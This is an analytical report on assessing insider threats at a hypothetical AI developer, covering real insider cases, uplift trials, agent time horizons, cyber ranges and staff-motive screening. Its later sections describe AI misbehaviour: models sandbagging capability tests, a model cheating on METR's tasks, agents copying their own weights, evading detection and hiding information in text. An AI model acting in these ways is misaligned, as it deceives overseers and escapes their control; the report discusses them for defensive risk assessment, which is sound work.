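Alfozan, a Saudi national and permanent US resident, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use it or attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

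When the FBI filed its complaint, OpenAI had been unable to recover the files on the recorder, so it was unclear whether it had captured anything. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the other evidence at that stage, mostly camera footage and computer logs. The FBI alleges that Alfozan asked one of OpenAI's internal AI agents which rooms hosted important meetings, and that he used an outside chatbot to help develop the recorder. After staff found the device, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, and according to the complaint it filmed him looking behind the television.

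Prosecutors first raised a Saudi connection in October, when they asked the court to keep the engineer in jail. Kanchwala's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Office Allegedly Had Saudi Backing* reports that their filing cited one-way tickets for his family that a Saudi official had paid for, and contact with a member of the royal family. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, a filing on 23 November claimed that his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI during September. Many involved "what may be trade secrets". He had allegedly sorted and transcribed them, and had a photograph of a confidential term sheet on his phone. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, published the next day, adds the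 claim that he uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox.

If OpenAI is right that the recorder was installed on about 28 September, that recorder cannot account for recordings made throughout the month. Either someone had placed a recorder there earlier, or most of the recordings came from elsewhere. A trial may settle the matter.

The defence denies any plot, and in a filing on 20 November his lawyer said that he had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had let investigators examine his phone. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times. In mid-November the prosecution conceded to the court that it was "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets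 or acted as a foreign agent.

Magistrate judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail in October but granted it on 24 November on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had certainly found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

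If the allegations are true, Alfozan's means included some skill with electronics and help from two AI systems, one of them his employer's. He had the opportunity because he could walk around the building. The evidence of motive is the weakest part of the case. Antena 3 reports that prosecutors say he repeatedly asked an OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. He was also in touch with the minister. But he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and was often present where people from Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia met, so an innocent man in his position would probably have known many of the same people. The questions about meetings are stronger evidence than the contacts because they have fewer obvious innocent explanations, though he may have just been curious about his own country.

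### ByteDance's intern and xAI's engineer

The ByteDance case concerns sabotage. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said its commercial models were unaffected and called the rumours that he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars exaggerated. In November Chinese media reported that ByteDance had sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, for altering code without permission. No judgment appears to be public.

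The intern had the means. He was the lead author of a paper that won a best-paper award in December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. His position gave him the opportunity, because he could change code that other people's work depended on. Chinese press reports said he was motivated by a quarrel over how his team allocated its computing resources. Such grievances are common in security practitioners' accounts of insiders, but nobody has publicly tested this explanation of his motive.

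xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in a California federal court in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, in July, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI and after selling about $7 million of xAI shares. xAI also said that he had admitted taking files at a meeting in August. In September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. An order like this holds matters in place until the court can look properly, and is not a finding that he stole anything.

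xAI then sued OpenAI as well. Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026, while allowing xAI to revise it, because xAI had not alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. No court had by then decided whether Li was liable. On xAI's account his means and opportunity were those of any engineer with access to the files, and his motive was a new job with a competitor. But a great many engineers move to competitors, and most presumably leave the files behind.

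### The four cases compared

| | Ding, Google | Alfozan, OpenAI | Intern, ByteDance | Li, xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Theft of documents about AI infrastructure (jury's finding) | Secret recording of meetings (alleged) | Sabotage of a training project (alleged) | Theft of files about Grok (alleged) |
| Means | Ordinary computer skills | Electronics skills and help from AI (alleged) | Expert knowledge of AI training | Ordinary engineering skills |
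| Motive | Business ambition; intent to help China not proved | Disputed | Reported grievance, unconfirmed | New job at a rival (alleged) |
| Opportunity | Access through his job | Entry to the building, with no right to use the room | Ability to change shared code | Access through his job |
| Status | Convicted of theft; both sides appealing | Pleaded not guilty; granted bail | Sued; no known judgment | Sued; no known final ruling |

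Skill barely distinguishes these people from their colleagues. Almost any engineer at Google could have done what Ding did, so for document theft Calder should assume that everyone with access has the means. Assessing skill becomes useful for harder acts, such as corrupting a training run so subtly that nobody notices.

Three of the four cases concern the proved or alleged theft of company secrets, which Delaney and colleagues leave out of their taxonomy. Only the ByteDance case clearly fits it. That is a poor result for a taxonomy meant to cover insider threats at AI developers, even one focused on internal models. Calder should add research secrets to its list of assets, including those that people only say aloud. It should also correct its ranking of staff by access, because an engineer with no access to weights or helpful-only models would not be among the 260 people near the top but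 could still overhear secrets when walking past a conference room.

Motive gave prosecutors the most trouble, partly because the law requires them to prove a particular intent, at a particular time, beyond reasonable doubt. Adams and Brown (2026) note in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine such proof. An assessor has an easier task, because Ding harmed Google whether he meant to enrich himself or the Chinese state, and either aim would have justified stopping him.

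Ding's case is harder for an assessor because his first known upload came before the first known talks about a job in China, and the evidence that he wished to help China came later still. He may have had plans in May 2022 that left no trace, or he may have taken the files with only a vague idea that they would be useful and found uses for them later. In either case, a company that waited for signs of a motive would have acted too late. Calder should not rate someone as low risk just because no motive is visible, and it should treat an unexplained store of company files as a danger whatever the person holding it currently intends.

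Opportunity was better documented than means or motive, in access logs and on camera, but those records helped only when somebody looked at them. More than eighteen months passed between Ding's first upload and the one that Google noticed. OpenAI's staff found the recorder within about two days, reportedly during a routine check, yet the alleged recordings go back weeks. xAI says it discovered the copying within a few weeks. Calder should therefore record, for each safeguard, both whether it exists and how long a breach would probably go unnoticed.

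### The cases nobody knows about

All four cases became public because someone noticed an act, traced it to a person and decided to pursue it. Each step excludes some cases, and not at random, so the known cases are subject to selection bias.

Suppose that 20 clumsy insiders and 20 careful ones steal from AI developers, and that the developers catch half of the clumsy ones but only one in 20 of the careful ones. The public would hear of ten clumsy thieves and one careful one. An analyst who generalised from these known cases would conclude that about 91 per cent of insiders are clumsy, when the true share is half. The analyst could correct the figure by dividing the number of known cases in each group by that group's detection rate, but could not learn the rate for careful insiders from known cases. Ding's lack of skill may help to explain why his case is known, and it is no guide to how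 capable Calder's worst insider would be.

The later steps also skew the public record. A company that catches a thief may dismiss them quietly to avoid a public trial in which it must describe its own secrets. Governments choose which cases to pursue, and the FBI's director called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities when he announced Alfozan's arrest. Cases with a possible link to a foreign state will therefore get more attention than cases such as an executive quietly exempting a project from monitoring. If foreign nationals make up a large share of the public cases, that partly reflects where investigators looked. Sabotage is probably under-represented too, because a ruined training run can look like the result of a bug, while a stolen file may turn up at a rival company.

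Like Cressey's interviews with embezzlers, the known cases also lack a comparison group. Ding had an undisclosed business and Li had a job offer from a rival, but nobody has counted the engineers who had similar businesses or offers and took nothing. Without that count, the cases cannot show how much either fact should raise suspicion, and a screening test based on such facts could flag many innocent people. The four cases also cannot be used to estimate the rate of insider attacks, because nobody knows how many other attacks there have been.

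No public case appears to involve a proven theft of a frontier model's weights by an insider. The nearest incidents are leaks of weights that the developer had already given to outsiders. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the weights of an older model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked them.

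This absence is only mildly reassuring. Developers guard weights more closely than documents, and the files are very large, so theft may really be rare. But a developer might also fail to notice a copy, or notice and keep quiet, and a capable state would have good reason to hide one. Calder's assessor can still use each known case by asking whether Calder would have noticed the same acts, and how soon. If Calder would have taken eighteen months to notice Ding's uploads, a more careful thief would probably go undetected for longer.

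## Assessing means: what staff and AI systems could do

A staff insider's means are the person's own skill, any help from outside backers, and the uplift from Calder's internal models, meaning how much more the person can do with a model's help. For each harm, the assessor judges all three together.

Job history gives a fair idea of skill. Perhaps only 30 of Calder's engineers know the training code well enough to weaken the next model's safety training and hide the change. Backing can make up for missing skill, since a foreign intelligence service can supply specialists to an administrator who knows nothing about AI. Calder will rarely know who has such backing, so when it considers theft of the weights, it should assume that any of the 200 people with access might have it.

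Uplift depends on which version of a model the person can use. Delaney and colleagues count resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something it would normally refuse) as evidence about means. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 60 people at Calder with helpful-only versions get few or no refusals, so the assessor should assume they can use all of the model's capabilities.

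### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial gives one group of people access to a model, withholds it from a similar group, and compares how they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

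The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate was about a fifth lower with AI (a ratio of 0.79), but nine successes are too few to show that AI made success less likely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate. Even ten successes in the AI group, twice as many as in the other group, would not have made the difference statistically significant by the usual standard.

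Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that there was some benefit. They had not planned this analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence. Other results also suggest a benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But the models often supplied wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

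The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn many novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It doesn't show how much the models of late 2026 would help, since a newer model may get the sequences right. It also doesn't cover experts. They have less to learn from a model, which should reduce the uplift, but they can also ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, which should increase it. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit from AI, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so this is weak evidence about a trained biologist on Calder's staff.

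Testing people at a computer is much cheaper than testing them in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* recruited ten people without a scientific background to answer written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience to do longer coding and agent-based tasks. A developer could repeat such a study for each new model, but it would not test laboratory work.

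Developers report tests of newer models in system cards, which they publish alongside the models. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers a trial on virology protocols with three groups: one used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, one used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and one had no AI. This design is closer to what Calder needs, because the comparison with Opus 4.6 isolates what the newer model adds, and a malicious employee would prefer the helpful-only version. But a good protocol doesn't show that someone could carry out the experiment, and the developer was testing its own product.

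### What a thief of weights would need

Someone who steals a model's weights still has to run them. Suppose Calder's model has a trillion weights of one byte each, which fill a terabyte of memory. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them would hold the weights but leave little room for the model's working memory, and a thief would probably want two servers. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, sixteen cost $48 an hour, which many of Calder's employees could afford for long enough to do harm.

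The thief also needs software that assembles the weights into a working model. This software is easy to get if the model's design is conventional. It is harder to get if Calder has invented its own design, and the thief might have to steal the code as well. Training away the safety measures takes more hardware and some expertise, though far less than training a model from scratch.

Hardware matters more to a thief with larger plans. A rival that wanted to run thousands of copies of the model for its own research would need a data centre. A state or a large company may already have one, so Calder should count hardware as an obstacle only for thieves who act alone and want to use the model at scale. An agent that copied its own weights would have no salary or bank account, so it would have to obtain computing power by fraud, by earning money online or with help from a human accomplice. The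 assessor should also test whether it could do any of these.

### How long a task an agent can complete

The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long people take over the same task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

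where P is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 80 per cent of four-hour tasks.

METR put the horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but only five of the 228 tasks in its collection were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was hard to measure because the model cheated. In June METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The model's horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts, and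 METR considers neither figure reliable.

METR released a new version in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models, so its figures don't directly measure the abilities of a stronger model inside Calder. Progress continued on coding, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

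Assessors can rely on the trend more than on any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in a horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from three minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

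Agents do worse in real work than their long time horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour ones, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. That is a fair warning about useful work, but it is less reassuring about sabotage, because an agent that fails to finish a job may still be able to spoil it. The 79 per cent rate is also for a job close to the training runs that a saboteur would attack.

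An agent that must not make even one noticeable mistake needs a success rate well above 50 per cent. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about ten minutes. Nobody can check this reliably yet. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99 per cent horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. It adds that its tasks are self-contained, while most human work that lasts months involves other people. But an agent whose failures look like ordinary bugs can try repeatedly, so it may need only a low success rate.

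### Simulated cyber attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds mock company networks called cyber ranges for models to attack. One model, Mythos Preview, completed a 32-step attack on a range named The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and a model solved it on first use. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had planted no route through the defences. It gave the models only a goal, to take administrative control of the research systems, and they did original security research to reach it. The median run by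 GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, which may be the fastest run.)

Because two models solve the range every time, it can't measure how much more they could do, and AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". But the range was easier to attack than a well-defended company in some respects. It had automated protection but no human defenders, its software lacked recent security updates, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

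Calder's agents would also start with more access than the models in Zero Energy, which began as outsiders with no login to the company's systems. The agents already have valid accounts in Calder's training systems. An agent that can break into a network from outside can probably misuse an account inside one, unless somebody is monitoring it.

Other tests of Astra gave more mixed results. Fortune (2026) reported that the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws in one of OpenAI's own tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's finding, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. The definition matters because OpenAI reserves its highest cyber rating, Critical, for models that can attack hardened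 systems without human help. Assessors should record which defences a test included instead of relying on the label.

### Acting unnoticed

An agent that can break into a system but sets off every alarm has little means of doing covert harm. On Irregular's tests, Astra scored 100 per cent at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52 per cent at evading detection, up from 51. Attack and concealment skills can evidently improve at different rates, so Calder should measure them separately. An agent that evades detection half the time in Irregular's tests may do better or worse against Calder's defences.

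Delaney and colleagues suggest also assessing whether a model can tell a test from real use, how much of its reasoning it puts in words that people can read, and whether it can hide information in ordinary-looking text. They also list persuasion, because an agent that can talk a reviewer into approving a bad change has less need to hide it.

### Deliberate underperformance

All these scores reflect a model's ability only if it tried. A model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do so if it recognised a test of dangerous skills and tended to avoid results that would lead the developer to restrict it. An assessor who trusted the low score would then wrongly conclude that the model lacked the means.

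Testers look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, mainly in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review that reasoning and judged sandbagging unlikely. It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist on whether anything might have made the results misleading. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for sandbagging during a 24-hour review before using it internally.

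Such checks work only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing reasonably well. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, a model may learn to leave out whatever looks bad. Anthropic has accidentally trained models this way at least twice, according to Delaney and colleagues. The incidents affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic said it was unsure how much they had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

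As a further check that requires no reading, Calder can train a copy of the model on a few worked examples of the task and test it again. A large jump in the score after so little training suggests that the model already had the ability. The jump would not show whether the model had been holding back or the testers had prompted it poorly, but an assessment of means should use the higher score in either case.

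### What added tools and training can do

Even at full effort, a model can score below what it could do in use, because the testers gave it too little time or too few tools. In its shorter cyber tasks, for example, AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to keep results comparable. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon, and its longest task would take a human expert only 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. In Zero Energy, a different kind of test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap.

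Outside evaluators also work under limits that insiders do not have. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its release in September. Calder's agents have the company's code and internal documents and are in use for months, and some of the company's staff can fine-tune a model. The assessor should therefore test the model with the tools and permissions the agents have, give it a generous budget, and repeat the test after any substantial upgrade to the tools.

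Tests also often leave out a skilled person working with the model. AISI noted that a human steering the agent could improve on the Zero Energy results, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. For Calder, the skilled person might be one of the 60 with a helpful-only version. Testing either the model or the person alone would understate what the two could do together.

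### Comparing an internal model with the best public one

A malicious employee could use public models even if Calder had none of its own, so the assessor needs to know what Calder's model adds. That means comparing it with the best model the employee could get elsewhere, including models whose weights anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. The assessor should test each model as the employee would find it, leaving on any safeguards that a public model's users cannot switch off and using Calder's helpful-only version without safeguards.

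Suppose Calder gives three groups of 100 people a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. Ten succeed with no AI, 20 with the best public model and 30 with Calder's helpful-only version. Calder's model triples the success rate compared with no AI, but its marginal contribution, the increase over the public model, is only a factor of 1.5. Calder should report all three rates, partly because critics object to a baseline that rises with every public release. It should also keep the groups large. With ten people in each, the same rates would give one, two and three successes, and chance could easily produce that difference.

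For agents, the assessor can give both models the same tasks and budget, then run Calder's model again with its internal tools to see how much the tools add. If both models succeed every time, they may still differ in time and cost. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, roughly two and a half times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

Public models can also give a wrong idea of how fast the gap is changing. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos, but that the results for Anthropic's internal models rule this out. The assessor should therefore compare Calder's newest internal model with whatever is public on the day of the test, rather than estimate the gap from the trend in public releases.

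## Assessing motive in staff

Hundreds of people at Calder have the means to copy a confidential file or spoil a training run, but almost none of them will, in large part because they have no motive to. Motive is also the hardest factor to assess in staff, because access logs don't record it and people who mean harm have good reason to hide it.

### What moves insiders

*Examining Best Practices in Threat Assessment from an Insider Threat Perspective*, a research review by Allen, Parsons and colleagues for the US Department of Homeland Security, sorts the motives of spies into money, ideology, and disgruntlement or revenge, and one person often has several. Americans convicted of espionage are nearly all middle class, and money is rarely their whole motive, since many people with equally saleable secrets never sell them. Jonathan Pollard, who worked for the US Navy and sold state secrets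 to Israel, took the payments but maintained that he only wanted Israel to have information it should already have been getting. An insider's own account of their motive is therefore weak evidence.

Pollard's case also involves divided loyalty, which can look like ideology from outside. People who leak secrets to the public are a somewhat different group. Allen and colleagues report that the most recent leakers studied by a US Defense Department research centre had strongly objected to something they saw at work, enjoyed playing the expert, and saw themselves as helping. An AI developer could employ similar people. An engineer who thinks Calder is reckless might corrupt a training run to slow it down, and one who thinks powerful AI should belong to everyone might publish the weights, each believing they were acting in the public interest.

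Ambition should be listed as a separate motive, because Ding seems to have wanted his own company more than he wanted to hurt Google. Coercion should also be listed separately, because a coerced employee may like their employer and hate what they are doing for the blackmailer. Coercion can also start suddenly after someone is hired, so a character assessment at hiring would not reveal it.

### The critical path

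*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) sets out the best-known model of how an employee comes to harm an employer. It draws on studies and case reports of spies, saboteurs, leakers and people who killed their colleagues.

One model of how staff become insider threats starts with predispositions they bring to the job, such as a drink problem, a psychiatric disorder that affects judgement, a habit of breaking rules, or ties to people with hostile interests. Stress at home, at work or over money then acts on these predispositions. Colleagues begin to see concerning behaviour, such as quarrels, absences or security violations. Finally, the organisation responds badly, either ignoring the signs or reacting so harshly that it makes matters worse. Risk grows as these four factors accumulate, roughly in that order. Very few staff ever experience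 all four, and good management can take someone off this path.

The supporting figures look striking at first. In one study, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. In another, 92 per cent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before they gave secrets to a foreign government. In a study of attacks on computer systems, employers had already noticed concerning behaviour by 80 per cent of the offenders.

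But these studies, as Shaw and Sellers report them, have no comparison group. If 90 per cent of Calder's honest engineers have also had a poor review or a row with a colleague, the figure of 92 per cent is almost useless as a warning sign. The figure for alcohol is harder to dismiss, though nine of the 24 spies said they drank more while spying, so the spying may have caused some of the drinking.

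The final stage is the most useful to an employer, because it concerns the employer's own conduct. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for spying on executives' messages. He hacked the company several years later, and said he did it because its security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him. Shaw and Sellers also report that dismissed employees committed more than 80 per cent of the sabotage in a study of critical infrastructure. This suggests that the weeks around a dismissal are dangerous and that a company can mishandle them, though it doesn't show that dismissal caused the sabotage, since companies tend to dismiss people they already have trouble with. Chelsea Manning, for example, the soldier who gave WikiLeaks a vast store of classified files, had been violent and was facing discharge when the US Army took away her weapon but left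 her access to its systems.

Shaw and Sellers overstate their case when they write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", because their evidence comes only from people who were caught, and those people may not be typical. Elsewhere they concede that nobody has properly established that it is possible to predict who will commit such acts. Allen and colleagues call the model foundational but say it has had only limited validation. Researchers still don't know how the factors affect one another or how to combine them into a score.

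### Several pathways, and the well-regarded thief

Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues (2024), in *The prince of insiders*, dispute the idea of a single path. They studied 86 cases of intellectual property theft, almost all drawn from American court documents. They coded about 40 kinds of behaviours and events, from photographing data to founding a competing firm, then tested which ones followed others more often than chance would explain.

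They found that thieves followed several routes, sometimes returning to earlier steps. Thieves approached competitors both before and after travelling abroad. Earlier research had suggested that thieves leave abruptly, but many stayed in their jobs after the first theft and kept stealing, sometimes selling to more than one buyer. Some had taken their jobs in order to steal.

Whitty and colleagues conclude that a thief may come across as a charming star employee rather than a disgruntled one. As part of their evidence, they asked ChatGPT-4 to rate remarks by 29 of the thieves for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate and deceive. The thieves averaged 3.82, compared with 3.35 in the general population. This is weak evidence because the population figure comes from a questionnaire on which people rate themselves, while ChatGPT-4 rated remarks from court papers, which are likely to feature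 evidence of deceit. Even taken at face value, the result means that about a quarter of the general population would score higher than the average thief.

The sequences need similar caution because each link that Whitty and colleagues describe in detail rests on three to six cases. Forty events can form more than 1,500 ordered pairs, so a few impressive links could arise by chance. They also acknowledge that they did not examine personal or work stress, so their study can't show that the thieves had no grievances.

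The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different acts. Someone who wants to hurt an employer usually has a grievance, while someone who wants to sell its files to a rival benefits from staying trusted for a few more months. When Calder assesses sabotage, it should look closely at grievances and at how it dismisses people. For theft, it should pay more attention to undisclosed companies, approaches to competitors and talks given to potential buyers. Whitty and colleagues cite an estimate that 65 per cent of such thieves had already accepted another job, but many honest employees also do this before they resign. Neither study offers much guidance on catastrophic misuse of an AI model, for which there are no comparable cases.

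Better data exist but are not public. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, collects files on closed cases directly from companies and government agencies. It argues that most existing frameworks are based on theory or on too little data. It compares patterns of malicious activity with ordinary activity at the same organisation, which provides the missing comparison group. MITRE reports that clusters of indicators for remote workers produced far fewer false alarms and misses than the single indicators most programmes use. It shares its framework only with vetted security professionals, so outsiders can't check the claim.

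### What an assessor can gather

Delaney and colleagues ask developers for three kinds of evidence about staff motive: how they vet people for high-risk roles, which security violations they have recorded, and how they handle individuals who cause concern. All of this evidence is indirect, and each kind can mislead in a different way.

Vetting before hiring can uncover a false name, an invented degree, serious debts or an undisclosed business. It is much worse at identifying people who will later do harm. Shaw and Sellers cite an early study of attacks on critical systems in which 30 per cent of the insiders had significant earlier violations, including arrests, so even a perfect search for such violations would have missed the other 70 per cent. A trained foreign agent will probably have an excellent record, and Delaney and colleagues accept that even world-class personnel security cannot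 eliminate that threat.

Checks can also miss available information. Aaron Alexis, a contractor who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, had been arrested several times but never convicted. Neither his employer nor the organisation that cleared him obtained the police records. Calder's assessor should therefore ask what each check covers, who carries it out, and whether it covers contractors as thoroughly as employees.

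People also change after they join. Whitty and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation, in which automated checks and reports of changed circumstances supplement scheduled reviews. Otherwise, a thief who passes an annual review can operate more or less freely until the next one. Continuous evaluation makes sense for the 260 or so people at Calder with access to weights or helpful-only models, but the intrusion is harder to justify for the other 4,700.

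Security violations are the most concrete evidence of the three. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, hacked into his supervisor's computer to get sensitive information. For each violation at Calder, the assessor should ask which asset it involved, whether the person had been warned before, and whether the explanation fits the work they were doing. The assessor should be more careful with totals, because recorded violations could double in the month after Calder installs better logging without staff becoming any less honest.

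Referrals, in which a colleague or manager reports a concern, can reveal plans that software would miss. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of attacks on financial firms' systems, which found that someone else, most often a co-worker, knew about the insider's plans or activities in 31 per cent of cases. But people hesitate to report concerns, because they may fear ruining a career or facing retaliation, or may think that management likes the person.

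A low number of flagged individuals is therefore doubtful evidence of safety, although Delaney and colleagues count it as such. If Calder had no referrals in a year from 5,000 people, the more likely explanation is that nobody trusted the process. The assessor will learn more from a sample of closed referrals, by checking how long each one waited before somebody looked at it, whether the reviewer spoke to the person concerned, and whether the company later mistreated the person who reported it.

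Delaney and colleagues also ask whether staff who believe that somebody is targeting them have a confidential way to report it. They place this under opportunity, but it also affects motive. Suppose a stranger tells a Calder engineer that her brother abroad will lose his job unless she sends some documents. If she would lose the work she loves by reporting the threat, she may well keep quiet and send a harmless document, which the stranger can then also use to blackmail her. The company needs to promise in advance that nobody will lose pay or standing for coming forward, and to know what help it can offer the family. A low number of reports may mean that there are few threats or that staff don't trust the channel, so the assessor should also survey staff anonymously about whether they know of it and would use it.

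### The base-rate problem

Shaw and Sellers suggest scoring this evidence by giving points for each factor and comparing the total with known cases. A program could use such a score to flag suspicious staff, but many of the people it flagged would be innocent because the base rate (the proportion of staff who are malicious) is low.

Suppose that five of Calder's 5,000 staff are malicious. A screen flags 90 per cent of malicious people and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. It will catch 4.5 of the five on average, and it will also flag 2 per cent of the 4,995 innocent people, or about 100. The share of flagged people who are malicious is

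(0.9 × 5) / (0.9 × 5 + 0.02 × 4,995) = 4.5 / 104.4 ≈ 4.3 per cent

So about 22 of every 23 people flagged have done nothing wrong and don't intend to. Innocent staff so outnumber malicious staff that even a small error rate results in many innocent people being flagged. The screen is still informative, since a flagged person is about 43 times as likely to be malicious as a randomly chosen member of staff.

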